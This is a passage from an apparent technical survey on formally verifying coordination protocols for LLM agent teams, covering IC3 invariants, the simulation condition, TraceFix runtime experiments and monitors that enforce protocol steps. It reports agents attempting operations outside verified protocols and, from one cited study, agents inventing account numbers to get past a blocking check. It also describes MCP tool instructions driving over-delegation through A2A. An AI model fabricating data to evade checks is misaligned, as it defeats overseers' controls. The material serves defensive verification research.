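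AFRA's main advantage comes from having the prover search for loops of unreachable states that can lead to a violation, like the one that defeats k-induction on the edit token. The proof needs a new fact to exclude each such loop. The prover looks for loops of one or two steps, and AFRA shows them to the LLM. On five families of industrial designs, adding this search raised the average score from 36.7% to 74.2%.

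### What is becoming cheaper

Finding an invariant for a written specification used to take an expert weeks or months, but for many protocols it now takes minutes or hours of computing. GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs on TLAPS-Bench cost $329, or about $11 for each property it proved, including its failures. For small protocols like those current agent teams use, finding the invariant is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

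People still have to decide what to prove. Human experts wrote or reviewed every property in AFRA's tests, and Ding and colleagues do not claim to automate choosing properties. The specification can also be wrong. While preparing TLAPS-Bench, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in specifications, although many of those specifications had already been through extensive model checking. In a specification of MongoDB's transactions, a transaction could use two routers with different read timestamps. Earlier model checking had missed the error because it used only one router.

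An attempted proof can expose this kind of error because the property fails when the specification allows too much. If the specification leaves out behavior that the real system allows, the proof can still succeed. Suppose the coordinator's code has the five-minute timeout but the edit-token model does not. IC3Syn could still find an invariant, and TLAPS could confirm it for any number of agents, even though two real agents could edit the file at the same time.

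## Modelling a language-model agent so that a proof covers it

A proof about the edit token covers real agents only if the model includes everything those agents can do to the token. The practical way to ensure this is to leave the LLM out of the model and allow any choice the protocol offers. Another way would be to include the LLM in the formula that describes a step, so that the solver checks the choices this particular LLM makes, but no current tool can do this for an LLM of useful size.

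### Why the network stays out of the solver

An LLM computes next-token probabilities from its fixed weights and its context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a context of a million tokens takes about 17 million bits, compared with five bits for the edit-token protocol.

The number of possible contexts is finite, though it has five million digits, so IC3 would finish eventually. But its first clause would start with 17 million literals, and trying to drop each one takes a solver query. At one query per second, that would take more than six months for one clause. Each query would also have to include the network's calculation, which takes billions of arithmetic operations per token. For many of the strongest LLMs, an outside user could not write this formula because the developers keep the weights secret.

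Treating the LLM as a black box and trying every input is no better. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that in the worst case a black-box verifier has to try them all. With 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁰ inputs of just four tokens, which would take about three million years to try at a million per second. They propose replacing the network with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with a number on each transition. So far their method covers single-layer transformers. It also needs the network's output on every combination of two strings up to a chosen length, which is about ten billion outputs even if each string has at most one token.

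Specialised verifiers for neural networks typically prove that the output stays acceptable for every input in a small region, such as all slightly altered versions of one photograph. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on each layer's values and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that verification is NP-complete even for networks built from the simple ReLU function, so the number of cases can grow exponentially. In practice, GPU memory is often the limit. In their tests, spreading the weights over two GPUs without loosening the bounds reduced peak memory by only 34 to 39 percent.

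Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tool α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, are much harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the organisers marked ten of its answers on other problems as incorrect. Such errors would not show up on the transformer problems, because their designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples.

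Work on language models has gone somewhat further. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for transformers of up to 265,000 parameters, at about 54 seconds per input, and for BERT-tiny, a very small pretrained language model. *BlockCert* (2025) works with TinyLlama, a chat model of 1.1 billion parameters, but it measures its error bounds on a set of test prompts and states explicitly that they are not guaranteed for all inputs.

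Faster verifiers would not be enough, because the property they would have to prove is false for most LLMs. For the edit token, the property is that an agent never edits the file without the edit token, whatever its context contains, including text from a malicious web page. An LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every tool call has some chance of occurring in every context, and even a perfect verifier would report a violation.

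*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) includes the actual LLM with less work. Its tool describes each reachable state to the LLM in a prompt, records the action the LLM picks, and gives the resulting system to a model checker. The checker can then calculate, for example, the exact probability that a simulated taxi driven by an LLM runs out of fuel. Checking the edit token this way would take only a handful of prompts. But the result holds only for one LLM, one wording of the prompt and one random seed, and only if the agent's choice depends on nothing but the current state. A working agent's context also contains what it has done so far, so the same protocol state can occur with very many different prompts.

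### The unconstrained-choice model

In an unconstrained-choice model, an LLM may pick any option the protocol offers. The state includes only the protocol's own variables, not the LLM's weights or context.

The table of steps for the edit token is already a model of this kind, since any step whose condition holds may happen next.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) takes the same approach to skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. It treats the LLM as an unpredictable adversary and argues that no assumption is safer for a method that ignores the LLM's internals. The proof covers the scripts and the code that carries out the agent's calls, but not the LLM.

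One such proof covers a careful LLM, a confused one, and one that follows instructions hidden in a document, because each makes only choices that the formal model allows. It also remains valid when the developer replaces the LLM with a new version.

### The simulation condition

The proof carries over to the real system only if the model leaves out nothing relevant. This requirement has a precise form.

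Let C be the set of states of the real system and C₀ the set of initial states. A real state covers the whole system, including every agent's context and notes, the messages in transit and the coordinator's records. Write c → c′ if the system can go from state c to state c′ in one step. For each real state c, let v(c) be the model state given by the values of the model's variables in c. For the edit token, v(c) consists of five Boolean values.

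As before, the model has initial states S₀ and a step relation R. The simulation condition has two parts:

1. If c is in C₀, then v(c) is in S₀.
2. If c → c′, then either (v(c), v(c′)) is in R or v(c′) = v(c).

In words, every real step either looks like a step the model allows or doesn't change the model's variables.

**Claim.** If Inv is an inductive invariant of the model, then v(c) satisfies Inv for every reachable real state c.

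**Proof.** We use induction on the number of steps needed to reach c. If c is initial, v(c) is in S₀ by part 1, so it satisfies Inv by initiation. Now suppose v(c) satisfies Inv and c → c′. By part 2, either v(c′) equals v(c), which satisfies Inv, or the model allows a step from v(c) to v(c′), and v(c′) satisfies Inv by consecution. ∎

Since Inv implies the safety property, every reachable real state is safe. The proof does not depend on how an agent chooses. An agent that spends ten minutes planning how to rename a function may change millions of bits of c without changing v(c).

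### How the condition can fail

The condition is easiest to check if only one small piece of code can change the model's variables. A reviewer then has to compare only that code with the model, because everything else in the system falls under the second option in part 2.

Even a short piece of code can go wrong if the coordinator handles two requests at the same time. Both handlers might check f and find the token free. The first then clears f and sets g1, and the second, relying on its outdated check, sets g2. This takes the system from {g1} to {g1, g2}, and no step in the table does this. The usual remedy is to make the check and the update a single indivisible operation, such as a database transaction.

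If the variables are poorly chosen, the condition can hold and the proof can still be useless. The five variables record which agent holds the token, but not which agent is editing the file. An edit made without the token, like the edits Cursor's agents made without the lock, leaves all five variables unchanged. Part 2 therefore permits it, so two agents could edit at the same time even though the proof is valid.

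To close this gap, we can add a variable e that becomes true once any agent has edited the file without holding the token, and require e to stay false. A system like Cursor's now fails the simulation condition, because a real step can make e true and no step in the model does. A system passes if a gateway, which is ordinary code between the agents and the file, rejects every such edit.

LLMs can help write the model, but model checking does not show whether the model matches the system. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate written plans into formal models with a goal to check. When the checker could process the translation, its verdict on whether the plan was valid was right 96 percent of the time, but several models passed without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do. Asking GPT-5 directly whether a plan was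 valid gave the right answer more than 99 percent of the time, so the formal step made the verdicts slightly less accurate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which only 25 to 34 percent of LLM translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### What the proof gains and what it cannot cover

The unconstrained-choice model shrinks the state from millions of bits to a few. It also makes agents on different LLMs interchangeable, as long as the protocol allows them all to take the same steps. The methods for any number of agents therefore apply, and the six quantified statements about the edit token hold for the whole team.

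This approach cannot prove anything that depends on an agent's good judgement. In the ToyConsensus protocol, reviewer agents can never settle on two different patches, but the model includes runs in which they all vote for the worst one. The edit-token model also includes runs in which an agent fills the file with nonsense or never gives the token back.

A check in code can sometimes replace an agent's judgement. If agents decide whether a patch is ready, no proof can guarantee anything about the patches they merge. Having code run the test suite and block any patch that fails makes it possible to prove that every merged patch passed the tests, though someone must still judge whether the tests are good.

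The model can also raise false alarms, since a violation may depend on a choice that a real LLM would almost never make. A developer can rule out this choice with an explicit assumption. The proof then holds only if the assumption is true, and only testing can support that assumption. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* regards such guarantees about an LLM's usual behaviour as extra reassurance that can't replace a worst-case proof.

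### The edit token with code checking every step

Suppose that ordinary code stores the five variables and gives agents two tool calls, take and release. The code rejects take i unless g_i is true, and release i unless h_i is true. The agents decide when to make these calls, and they can make them at the wrong time:

| What an agent does | Effect on the variables |
|---|---|
| Agent 2 calls take without a grant | None, because the code rejects the call |
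| Agent 1 calls release twice | The first call returns the token and the code rejects the second |
| Agent 1 keeps the token for a week | None |
| Agent 2 announces in a message that it has the token | None |

Every call the code accepts is a step in the original table, and everything else leaves the variables unchanged. The simulation condition and all ten clauses therefore hold, whatever the agents do.

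The coordinator can also be an LLM, if it only chooses which agent gets the token next. The original model already lets the coordinator grant the token to either agent whenever f is true. As long as the code checks f before sending a grant, the LLM's choices may be unfair but cannot put a second token into circulation.

### The edit token with an LLM judging returns

Now suppose there is no release call. Agents write to the coordinator in ordinary language, and an LLM decides from their messages whether the token has come back. Agent 1 writes, "Finished the parser, moving on to the tests." Agent 1 still needs the file for the tests, but the coordinator takes the message to mean that Agent 1 is done with it.

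In an unconstrained-choice model, the coordinator may make this mistake at any time. The model therefore needs a new step, the mistaken return, which requires f to be false, sets f to true and changes nothing else. The following run is now possible:

| Step | Variables that are true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | f |
| Grant 1 | g1 |
| Take 1 | h1 |
| Mistaken return | f, h1 |
| Grant 2 | g2, h1 |
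| Take 2 | h1, h2 |

After five steps, both agents hold the token. No run can reach this state in fewer steps, because it takes two grants, two takes and a step in between that makes the token appear free.

Checking the old invariant is enough to reveal the problem, as it was with the five-minute timeout. The mistaken return breaks the four clauses that forbid the token from being free while an agent holds it or has a grant in transit, whereas the timeout broke only the two about grants in transit.

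The opposite mistake does not violate safety. If agent 1 returns the token and the coordinator fails to notice, all five variables are false, which the invariant allows, although nobody can edit the file any more. So the LLM can be allowed to delay declaring the token free, as long as code confirms that the token came back.

The same test works for every decision in the protocol. We let an LLM make the decision freely and look for a violation:

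| Decision | Result if an LLM decides freely | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent gets the token next | All ten clauses hold | LLM |
| When to take a granted token | All ten clauses hold | LLM |
| When to release the token | All ten clauses hold | LLM |
| Whether the token has come back | Violation in five steps | Code |
| Whether an agent has a grant | Violation in two steps: both agents take the token without one | Code |
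| Whether an agent may edit the file | Violation in one step: an agent edits without the token | Code |

A developer could also change the protocol so that it tolerates the coordinator's mistake. Each grant could carry a number, and the gateway could accept edits only from the agent with the latest number. After a mistaken return, the next grant would then end agent 1's access to the file. Agent 1 might have to leave its work half finished, but the two agents couldn't both edit. The safety property would need to refer to the latest grant instead of to h1 and h2. All of this assumes that code stores the variables. A later section covers protocols that rely on an agent's memory.

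### ZipperGen

Bollig and colleagues also allow an LLM to return anything of the right type, but they avoid searching for an invariant. A developer writes one global workflow for all the agents, and their system, ZipperGen, generates a separate program for each. If an LLM has to decide whether a plan needs review, its answer must be true or false, and the workflow contains a branch for each.

In the introductory example, a planner always sends its plan to an executor and, if it requests a review, also to a human reviewer. An orchestrator then combines the reviewer's critique with the executor's result. The executor may finish first, so if the orchestrator processed messages as they arrived, it could take the result before the critique. The workflow does not allow that order, and the run could never finish properly.

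ZipperGen prevents this by giving every branch and loop an owner, the one agent that decides which way to go. The generated program sends the owner's decision to every other agent in that branch or loop. The orchestrator is therefore notified that a review is under way and waits for the critique before reading the result.

Bollig and colleagues prove that the generated programs never deadlock, in the sense that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. The theorem covers every workflow that passes ZipperGen's type checks, so new workflows that pass don't need their own proofs. The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked all their results. The proofs cover the workflow language but not the Python implementation that runs the agents, which is ordinary code written to follow the same definitions.

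The guarantee assumes that every loop ends and every LLM call eventually returns, and it doesn't ensure that the runtime gives every agent a turn. Each workflow has a fixed set of agents. Bollig and colleagues leave non-returning LLM calls to future work.

Since the theorem covers every accepted workflow, an LLM can write workflows while the system is running. Bollig and colleagues tried this with a small arithmetic task shared among three calculator agents. GPT-4.1, by now an old model, produced an acceptable workflow on its first attempt in all ten runs, but only six gave the right answer. The task required the whole result to be 0 if a division by zero occurred. The faulty workflows ran to completion without a deadlock, but they applied this rule only to the division and returned −10.

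### Building a safe protocol or searching for an invariant

ZipperGen's approach suits properties that every workflow should have, such as freedom from deadlock. Most of the first-attempt failures that Xia and colleagues found in LLM-written protocols were deadlocks, which a language like ZipperGen's would have ruled out. Type checking a workflow is also quick and always finishes, while an invariant search may not.

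The developer still has to write the workflow so that it obeys any rule about a particular shared resource. For example, a valid ZipperGen workflow can send two agents to edit the same file at once. The developer can prevent this with a loop in which the coordinator picks an agent, sends it the file, and waits for its reply before picking the next. Edits then happen one at a time, so this workflow needs no token. But agents can no longer ask for the file whenever they like, and the loop has to end, whereas the edit-token protocol can run forever.

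An invariant search can start from existing rules, including ones written without a proof in mind, and can check any state property that the model's variables express. Its result applies to the model, so someone still has to show that the running code satisfies the simulation condition. ZipperGen generates the agents' programs from the workflow, and its theorem covers that translation. Both approaches need a separate mechanism to stop agents from reaching the file by another route.

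## Do running agents keep to a verified protocol?

The best evidence on whether LLM agents follow a verified protocol comes from TraceFix, a system Xia and colleagues built to write and check coordination protocols and then run agents on them. TraceFix uses the model checker TLC, which lists the reachable states one by one, rather than IC3. But running agents can differ from the model in the same ways whichever tool checks it.

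### How TraceFix builds a protocol

An LLM (Claude Opus 4.6 in these experiments) reads a plain-language task description and writes a protocol in two layers. The first, the topology, lists the agents, their shared locks and counters, and the channels between them, with the message labels each channel allows. The second is a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation for algorithms that translates into TLA+. Where an agent has to make a judgement, such as whether to approve a draft or ask for changes, the program includes both options and TLC explores both.

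TLC then checks four properties:

- No two agents hold the same lock.
- The agents never get stuck waiting for each other.
- No agent finishes while still holding a lock.
- No messages are left over once all the agents have finished.

These are all conditions on individual states, so IC3 could check them too. None of them requires the agents to do the task, so a protocol in which every agent stops immediately would pass.

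When TLC finds a violation, it returns the run that leads to it, and the LLM edits the PlusCal programs. In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor produce a survey paper. TLC found a 97-step run that ended in deadlock. The analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. The reviewer asked a researcher for revisions, and the researcher sent the analyst new data and waited indefinitely for figures. The reviewer was waiting for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. After the repair, the analyst stopped only when every researcher had finished. A second repair fixed a similar mistake in the reviewer's program.

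Of the 48 protocols, 30 (62.5%) passed at the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 for easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 for hard ones. None needed more than four repairs. Message passing caused most of the problems. The protocols for all nine tasks that used locks without messages passed first time, and Xia and colleagues note that LLMs reliably reproduce the standard technique of taking locks in alphabetical order. Writing and verifying a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 per task on average.

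### What TLC's verdict covers

Each protocol has between three and seven named agents, and TLC's result applies only to those agents. In most of the tasks the agents have different jobs, so it isn't clear what a larger version would be. For example, a survey paper with a hundred researchers might need more than one analyst. Methods like IC3PO generalise over interchangeable agents, and these protocols often have few of them.

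The lock-only tasks are an exception, because their agents do nearly identical work. In the task where developers edit shared code modules, there are as many locks as agents, and the number of states grows about eightfold with each added agent and lock:

| Agents | Distinct states |
|---|---|
| 3 | 525 |
| 5 | about 33,000 |
| 7 | about 2.1 million |

The seven-agent check took 57 seconds. At the same speed and rate of growth, ten agents would take about eight hours, and fifteen agents would take 30 years. TLC could run faster by treating states that differ only in the agents' names as the same, but it would still check only one team size at a time.

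TLC also needs a limit on queue length, which defaults to three messages per channel. TraceFix reports a violation if a queue would exceed the limit, so a pass at that limit shows that no queue in the model ever holds more than three messages. Xia and colleagues repeated the check with limits of five and seven on the five hard tasks with the most channels. Four passed again, as expected if their queues never exceed three messages. The fifth exceeded the five-minute time limit at every queue limit, including three. Its original pass presumably relied on a lower queue limit or a simpler model.

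### Four ways to run the agents

TraceFix puts each agent's verified program into its prompt word for word. Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the agents:

- **Monitored:** code checks that each message uses a declared channel and label, and that each lock request names a declared lock. Locks block, so an agent can't take one that another agent holds. Only the prompt tells the agent what order to do things in.
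- **Mediated:** a mediator handles all locks and messages on the agents' behalf, following the protocol.
- **Prompt-only:** the agents have the same tools and prompts, but the code checks only that the tool exists.
- **Chat-only:** the agents talk in a shared chat room, with no locks, channels or protocol.

They ran all 48 tasks with two small OpenAI models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, and with zero, one or two injected faults, such as a failed tool call. With three repetitions of each combination, this came to 3,456 runs. The results for gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row, were:

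| Runtime | Average share of objectives met | Runs meeting all objectives | Deadlock or livelock | Lock violations, total | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% | 0 | 93 s |
| Prompt-only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% | 8 | 136 s |
| Mediated | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% | 0 | 125 s |
| Chat-only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 879 | 229 s |

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. TLC did not check for livelocks, so they don't contradict its verdict.

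The agents regularly attempted operations outside the protocol, even with the verified program in their prompts. The monitor rejected about three operations per run with gpt-5-mini and more than five with gpt-5-nano.

With the weaker model, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 points in the monitored and mediated runs, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two conditions. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol for this difference, but the prompt-only agents also had the verified protocol, just without enforcement. Comparing the monitored and prompt-only runs therefore measures the value of the monitor and gives little evidence about the value of verification.

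### Why deadlocks remain

In the TLA+ model, a state records which step each agent has reached, which messages are waiting and which agent holds each lock. Of these, code fully controls only the locks when the agents run. Whatever an agent decides to do, it gets a lock only if the lock is free. The simulation condition from the previous section therefore holds for the locks, and mutual exclusion carries over to the running system. Mutual exclusion would hold even if TLC had never checked the protocol, because the blocking locks guarantee it on their own.

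Avoiding deadlock also depends on the order of steps. Suppose the verified program requires a developer agent to release the code repository before requesting the build server, but the agent requests the build server while still holding the repository. The monitor accepts the request because the agent is allowed to use both locks. If another agent holds the build server and requests the repository, both wait forever. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks in monitored runs to departures from the verified order.

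The edit-token protocol would have a worse problem if it relied on messages and a monitor of this kind. Suppose agent 1 returns the token with a "release" message, and the coordinator grants it to agent 2. Agent 1 then sends "release" again. The channel and label are valid, so the monitor lets the message through. If the coordinator accepts the message and grants the token to agent 1 while agent 2 still holds it, both agents can edit the file. The code in the previous section records who holds the token, so it would reject the second release.

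Enforced locks would have stopped Cursor's agents from updating the shared file without the lock, but not from holding locks for too long, which Cursor also reported.

Mediation had the lowest deadlock rate, but fewer than half of the mediated runs met all their objectives. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator had no way to adapt when one of the task's own tools failed unexpectedly. Many runs completed most of their objectives and then stalled on the last few. Monitored agents could improvise after a failure, but they could also depart from the verified order.

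This looks more like a weakness of the particular mediator or protocols than a general drawback of enforcement. A protocol can include steps for retrying a failed tool or handing the work to another agent, and a mediator can enforce those steps. But someone has to anticipate the failures and add the steps to the protocol model before checking it.

### What verification adds

Xia and colleagues tested the value of verification separately. For each of 15 tasks, they ran a protocol that had failed TLC's check and the repaired version that passed, both under the monitor. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the failed protocols and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the verified ones. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%.

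This is good evidence that verification helps even when agents follow the protocol imperfectly. The gain was smallest without injected faults, which makes sense because faults make agents take the retry paths that an unverified protocol is most likely to get wrong. The verified protocols still deadlocked more often here than the 8.8% average across all 48 tasks. The comparison includes only tasks whose first protocol failed, and these are probably harder.

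In one of the 15 tasks, TLC found a deadlock that never occurred in nine test runs, so testing would have been a poor substitute. In the failed version, a developer could hold the repository while waiting for the build server, and an agent running the automated tests could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. With two injected tool faults, however, the failed version met 70.8% of its objectives, while the repaired version met all of them.

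The two language models in these tests are small and more than a year old. Stronger ones may follow the prompts more closely, which would reduce the deadlocks. But nothing would prevent an agent from departing from the verified order, so the guarantee that TLC gives for the formal model would still not extend to the running agents.

### Repairs that simplify the model

Five of the 29 repairs were for timeouts, which occurred because TLC had too many states to explore. All five were on hard tasks with retry loops and many choices. The LLM could make such a protocol pass the check by reducing the queue limit or simplifying how agents retry. Xia and colleagues say these simplifications applied to the model, while the running system kept the original retries.

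This breaks the simulation condition, because agents that retry in ways the model leaves out can reach states TLC never examined.

The experiment gives some evidence that this matters. Verified protocols did clearly better on tasks where the first version had deadlocked. The results were mixed on tasks where the first check had timed out. One task showed no difference between the failed and verified versions, and another showed only a moderate difference.

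An automatic repair loop makes this problem easy to miss because it stops as soon as the checker reports no violations. It can stop because a repair removed the behaviour that caused a violation or took too long to check, even if the protocol wasn't fixed. To guard against this, a developer could list the behaviour that every repair must preserve, such as "a researcher can revise a section twice", and have TLC check that it is still possible. IC3 might also reduce the need to simplify, since it doesn't list states and can ignore details that don't matter to the proof. Whether it would do so on these protocols is unknown.

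### Enforcing the order of steps

The most direct remedy for the remaining deadlocks is a monitor, written in code, that records which step each agent has reached. Xia and colleagues call this the most immediate next step for TraceFix. The monitor would reject any coordination operation that the verified program doesn't allow at that point. Each accepted operation would then match a step in the model, so the agents could not deadlock by taking steps in the wrong order. An agent could still refuse to take its next step, which is a liveness problem.

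In *Concordat* (2026), a developer writes a protocol as a finite set of states and the named actions allowed in each, and the system checks and enforces it while the agent runs. For example, a refund agent might be allowed to pay a refund only after looking up the order. The paper also describes XFlow, a system in which the protocol's current state determines which tools an agent may call and when a person must approve. Bollig and colleagues suggest deriving monitors from ZipperGen's global workflows, but leave this to future work.

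Strict enforcement doesn't have to reduce task completion. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which lets developers write rules about the order of an agent's actions and translates them into logical formulas. A solver then steers the LLM away from forbidden tool calls while the LLM is generating them. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C has the model produce a permitted call instead of just rejecting a forbidden one, so the agent can continue its task.

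The same survey describes an experiment by Sah and colleagues in which blocking alone did much worse, on customer-service tasks with two open-weight models. Their system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked an action, agents often made up account numbers or other identifiers to get past the check. The survey gives this finding its lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study in a narrow domain. It is still consistent with the mediated TraceFix runs, where agents avoided bad actions but often failed to finish.

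A check itself usually takes little time. AgentSpec, a system for writing rules about agents' actions, takes milliseconds per rule, which is negligible next to an LLM's response time. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no overhead measurements for five of the six monitoring systems it compared, and none of the 38 studies it reviewed reported the effect on total time per task. In TraceFix, monitored runs were the fastest of the four arrangements, perhaps because agents spent less time recovering from coordination mistakes.

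The larger cost comes from using several agents. A monitored run cost about $0.19 on average, compared with $0.10 for one agent doing the whole task in sequence. The single agent took 304 seconds, more than three times as long, but it didn't need a coordination protocol.

### Checks on messages between agents

Many agents communicate through two general standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to one another. Neither specifies the coordination rules for a particular job, so a developer has to add them.

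Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, put a proxy between agents to do this for negotiations and auctions. The proxy checks each message against a list of rules before delivering it. For example, each offer in a negotiation must carry the next turn number, and only the auctioneer may see a bid in a sealed-bid auction before bidding closes. The proxy returns illegal messages to the sender and delivers suspicious but legal ones with a note attached.

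The paper describes this as much lighter than model checking, since it checks individual messages rather than all the states the system can reach. Someone must still prove that no sequence of legal messages can lead to a bad state. An inductive invariant could provide that proof, while the proxy makes sure each message corresponds to a step in the model.

The experiments used two small Llama models, with 30 trials in each condition. In the negotiation, agents given a structured protocol always reached agreement, with or without the proxy. The proxy made the quality of the agreements more consistent but had little effect on the average. With the proxy, average quality rose from 75.8% to 78.2% of the best possible joint outcome for one model and fell from 83.5% to 82.8% for the other.

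Such checks don't ensure that agents in the auction bid exactly what the item is worth to them, because the proxy accepts any amount as a legal bid. Under the auction's rules, bidding that value is in each agent's interest. The winning agent did so in all 30 trials with one model but in only one of 30 with the other. The item still went to the right bidder every time.

The standards themselves can also have flaws. *AgentRFC* (2026) used TLA+ to check five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, against eleven security principles and found 33 violations in the specifications. It also examined MCP and A2A running through a shared bridge, where malicious instructions arriving through an MCP tool can lead an agent to delegate more authority through A2A than it was meant to. Separate proofs for each protocol would not rule this out, because the problem arises from the connection between them.

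### How large the verified systems are

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies it reviewed applied model checking to long tasks such as fixing bugs in real software, which can take hundreds of actions. This limit applies to checking an agent's plan in detail, but it matters less for coordination rules because an inductive invariant covers runs of any length.

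The number of agents is a more serious limit. Model checking takes polynomial time in the size of a single agent's model, but it is PSPACE-complete when the input is a set of concurrent agents. Only two of the 38 studies verify multi-agent systems, and both reduce the system to a single automaton. One checks how factory robots divide up tasks. The other, AgentVerify, treats the LLM as a component that may choose anything inside a finite-state machine. Developers can combine its separate rules for memory, tool calls, skills and human approval.

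AgentVerify essentially uses the unconstrained-choice model for the LLM. But a model that follows a single thread of control can miss errors that occur only when two agents act at once, such as when two requests both find the edit token free. The survey also rates the AgentVerify study as having a high risk of bias, so the study's results are weak evidence about agents in real use.

Other methods can handle larger systems because they check less. AgentProof checks the graph of steps a developer defines for an agent, and takes under a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It found that 55% of 18 workflows broke a rule requiring human approval. But the survey lists it as covering only single-agent workflows, and the graph has to exist before the agent starts.

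TraceFix isn't among the survey's 38 studies. It does model concurrent agents, over runs of nearly a hundred steps, so the survey's figures somewhat understate what model checkers can do for coordination.

### The missing IC3 experiment

Literature searches in December 2026 found no published use of IC3 on a coordination protocol for LLM agents. The searches covered IC3 under both its names, invariants for any number of agents, the model checker nuXmv, and Spacer, a solver that uses a version of IC3. Unpublished work may exist, and the searches could have missed a paper that uses IC3 inside another tool without mentioning it prominently.

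The nearest results either apply IC3 to protocols or combine it with LLMs. Cao and colleagues used IC3 on 29 distributed protocols, but those coordinate ordinary programs. The work with LLMs has so far used them to improve the search. In Fan and colleagues' hardware checker, an LLM proposes facts for the proof, and in *IC3-Evolve* (2026), an LLM improves the heuristics that guide IC3.

Researchers who verify agent protocols have chosen tools other than IC3. *μACP* (2026) introduces a protocol with four kinds of message and checks it with TLC and the proof assistant Coq, but its TLC model leaves out the content of the messages. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) searches for inductive invariants, as IC3 does, but for systems of neural networks with memory that are not LLMs. The search either starts from the initial states and repeatedly adds the states that can follow, or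 starts from all states and narrows the set. It stops if it hasn't found an invariant after a fixed number of rounds, and the paper notes that finding invariants in practice isn't straightforward.

Perhaps nobody has needed IC3 here yet. TLC verified the final version of every TraceFix protocol within a minute, although it had timed out on some earlier versions. Many of the teams also consist of agents with different jobs, so a proof covering any number of agents would have little to generalise over. A natural first experiment would be to translate a lock-only task into a language that IC3PO accepts, search for an invariant with three or four agents, and check whether it holds for any number. A successful proof would cover the fifteen-agent team that TLC might need decades to check. The same experiment on a task with retries would show whether IC3 can handle the behaviour that TraceFix had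 to simplify.

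## When safety depends on what agents remember and what messages say

Models of coordination protocols usually borrow three assumptions from ordinary distributed programs: the text of a message doesn't change what its reader may do, a fixed list of relations describes everything relevant, and each participant reliably remembers what it has done. LLM agents can break all three, and IC3 cannot test them because the modeller makes them before the search begins.

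### Messages whose content matters

A program is data-independent with respect to a type of value if it can receive, store, copy and send values of that type and test whether two are equal, but do nothing else with them. *On model checking data-independent systems with arrays without reset*, by Lazić, Newcomb and Roscoe, traces the idea to work by Wolper in 1986 and gives communication protocols as an example. A protocol that delivers files, for instance, works the same way whatever the files contain. *An expectation transformer approach to predicate abstraction and data independence* (2010) reports Wolper's observation that many distributed protocols are data-independent and that a model checker can analyse them accurately.

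Data independence allows a model to leave out the content of messages. If we give each distinct text its own number, two numbers are equal exactly when the texts they replace are equal. The program can detect only whether texts are equal, so only the number of possible values can affect its behaviour.

Suppose a reviewer approves patches and code stores the approval as a single yes-or-no variable. The author submits a patch, the reviewer approves it, the author replaces it with another, and the code merges the replacement, which nobody has reviewed. A model with two possible patches is enough to find this error. To fix it, the code can store the approved patch and merge only an identical one. Two patches are also enough to check the corrected rule, because it depends only on whether the current patch is the same as the approved one.

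LLM agents are not data-independent, because they read messages to decide what to do. *A type reduction theory for systems with replicated components* (2012) defines data independence to exclude any operation on a value that could influence the program's control flow. An agent that skips a check because it read "the tests already passed" in a message performs such an operation.

A proof still holds if the text affects only which permitted step an agent chooses, because the unconstrained-choice model already includes every such choice. For example, agent 1 might release the edit token early in response to a message. The proof fails when the text affects which steps are permitted, as when an LLM coordinator takes "Finished the parser" to mean that the token has been returned.

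The remedy is to give each message a label from a fixed list, such as "request" or "release", along with a free-text body. The code that enforces the rules reads the label and may test whether two bodies are identical, but it never interprets a body. This makes the code data-independent with respect to the bodies, even though the agents do interpret them.

Lazić and colleagues extend the method to arrays, which could represent a shared notes store. They check a fault-tolerant memory in which a read must return the last value written until a given number of faults have occurred. Their result holds for any memory size and any kind of stored data. The procedure always finishes, but it can reject a correct system. The method also excludes operations that overwrite every cell at once, such as clearing an entire notes store.

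### Facts with no exact test

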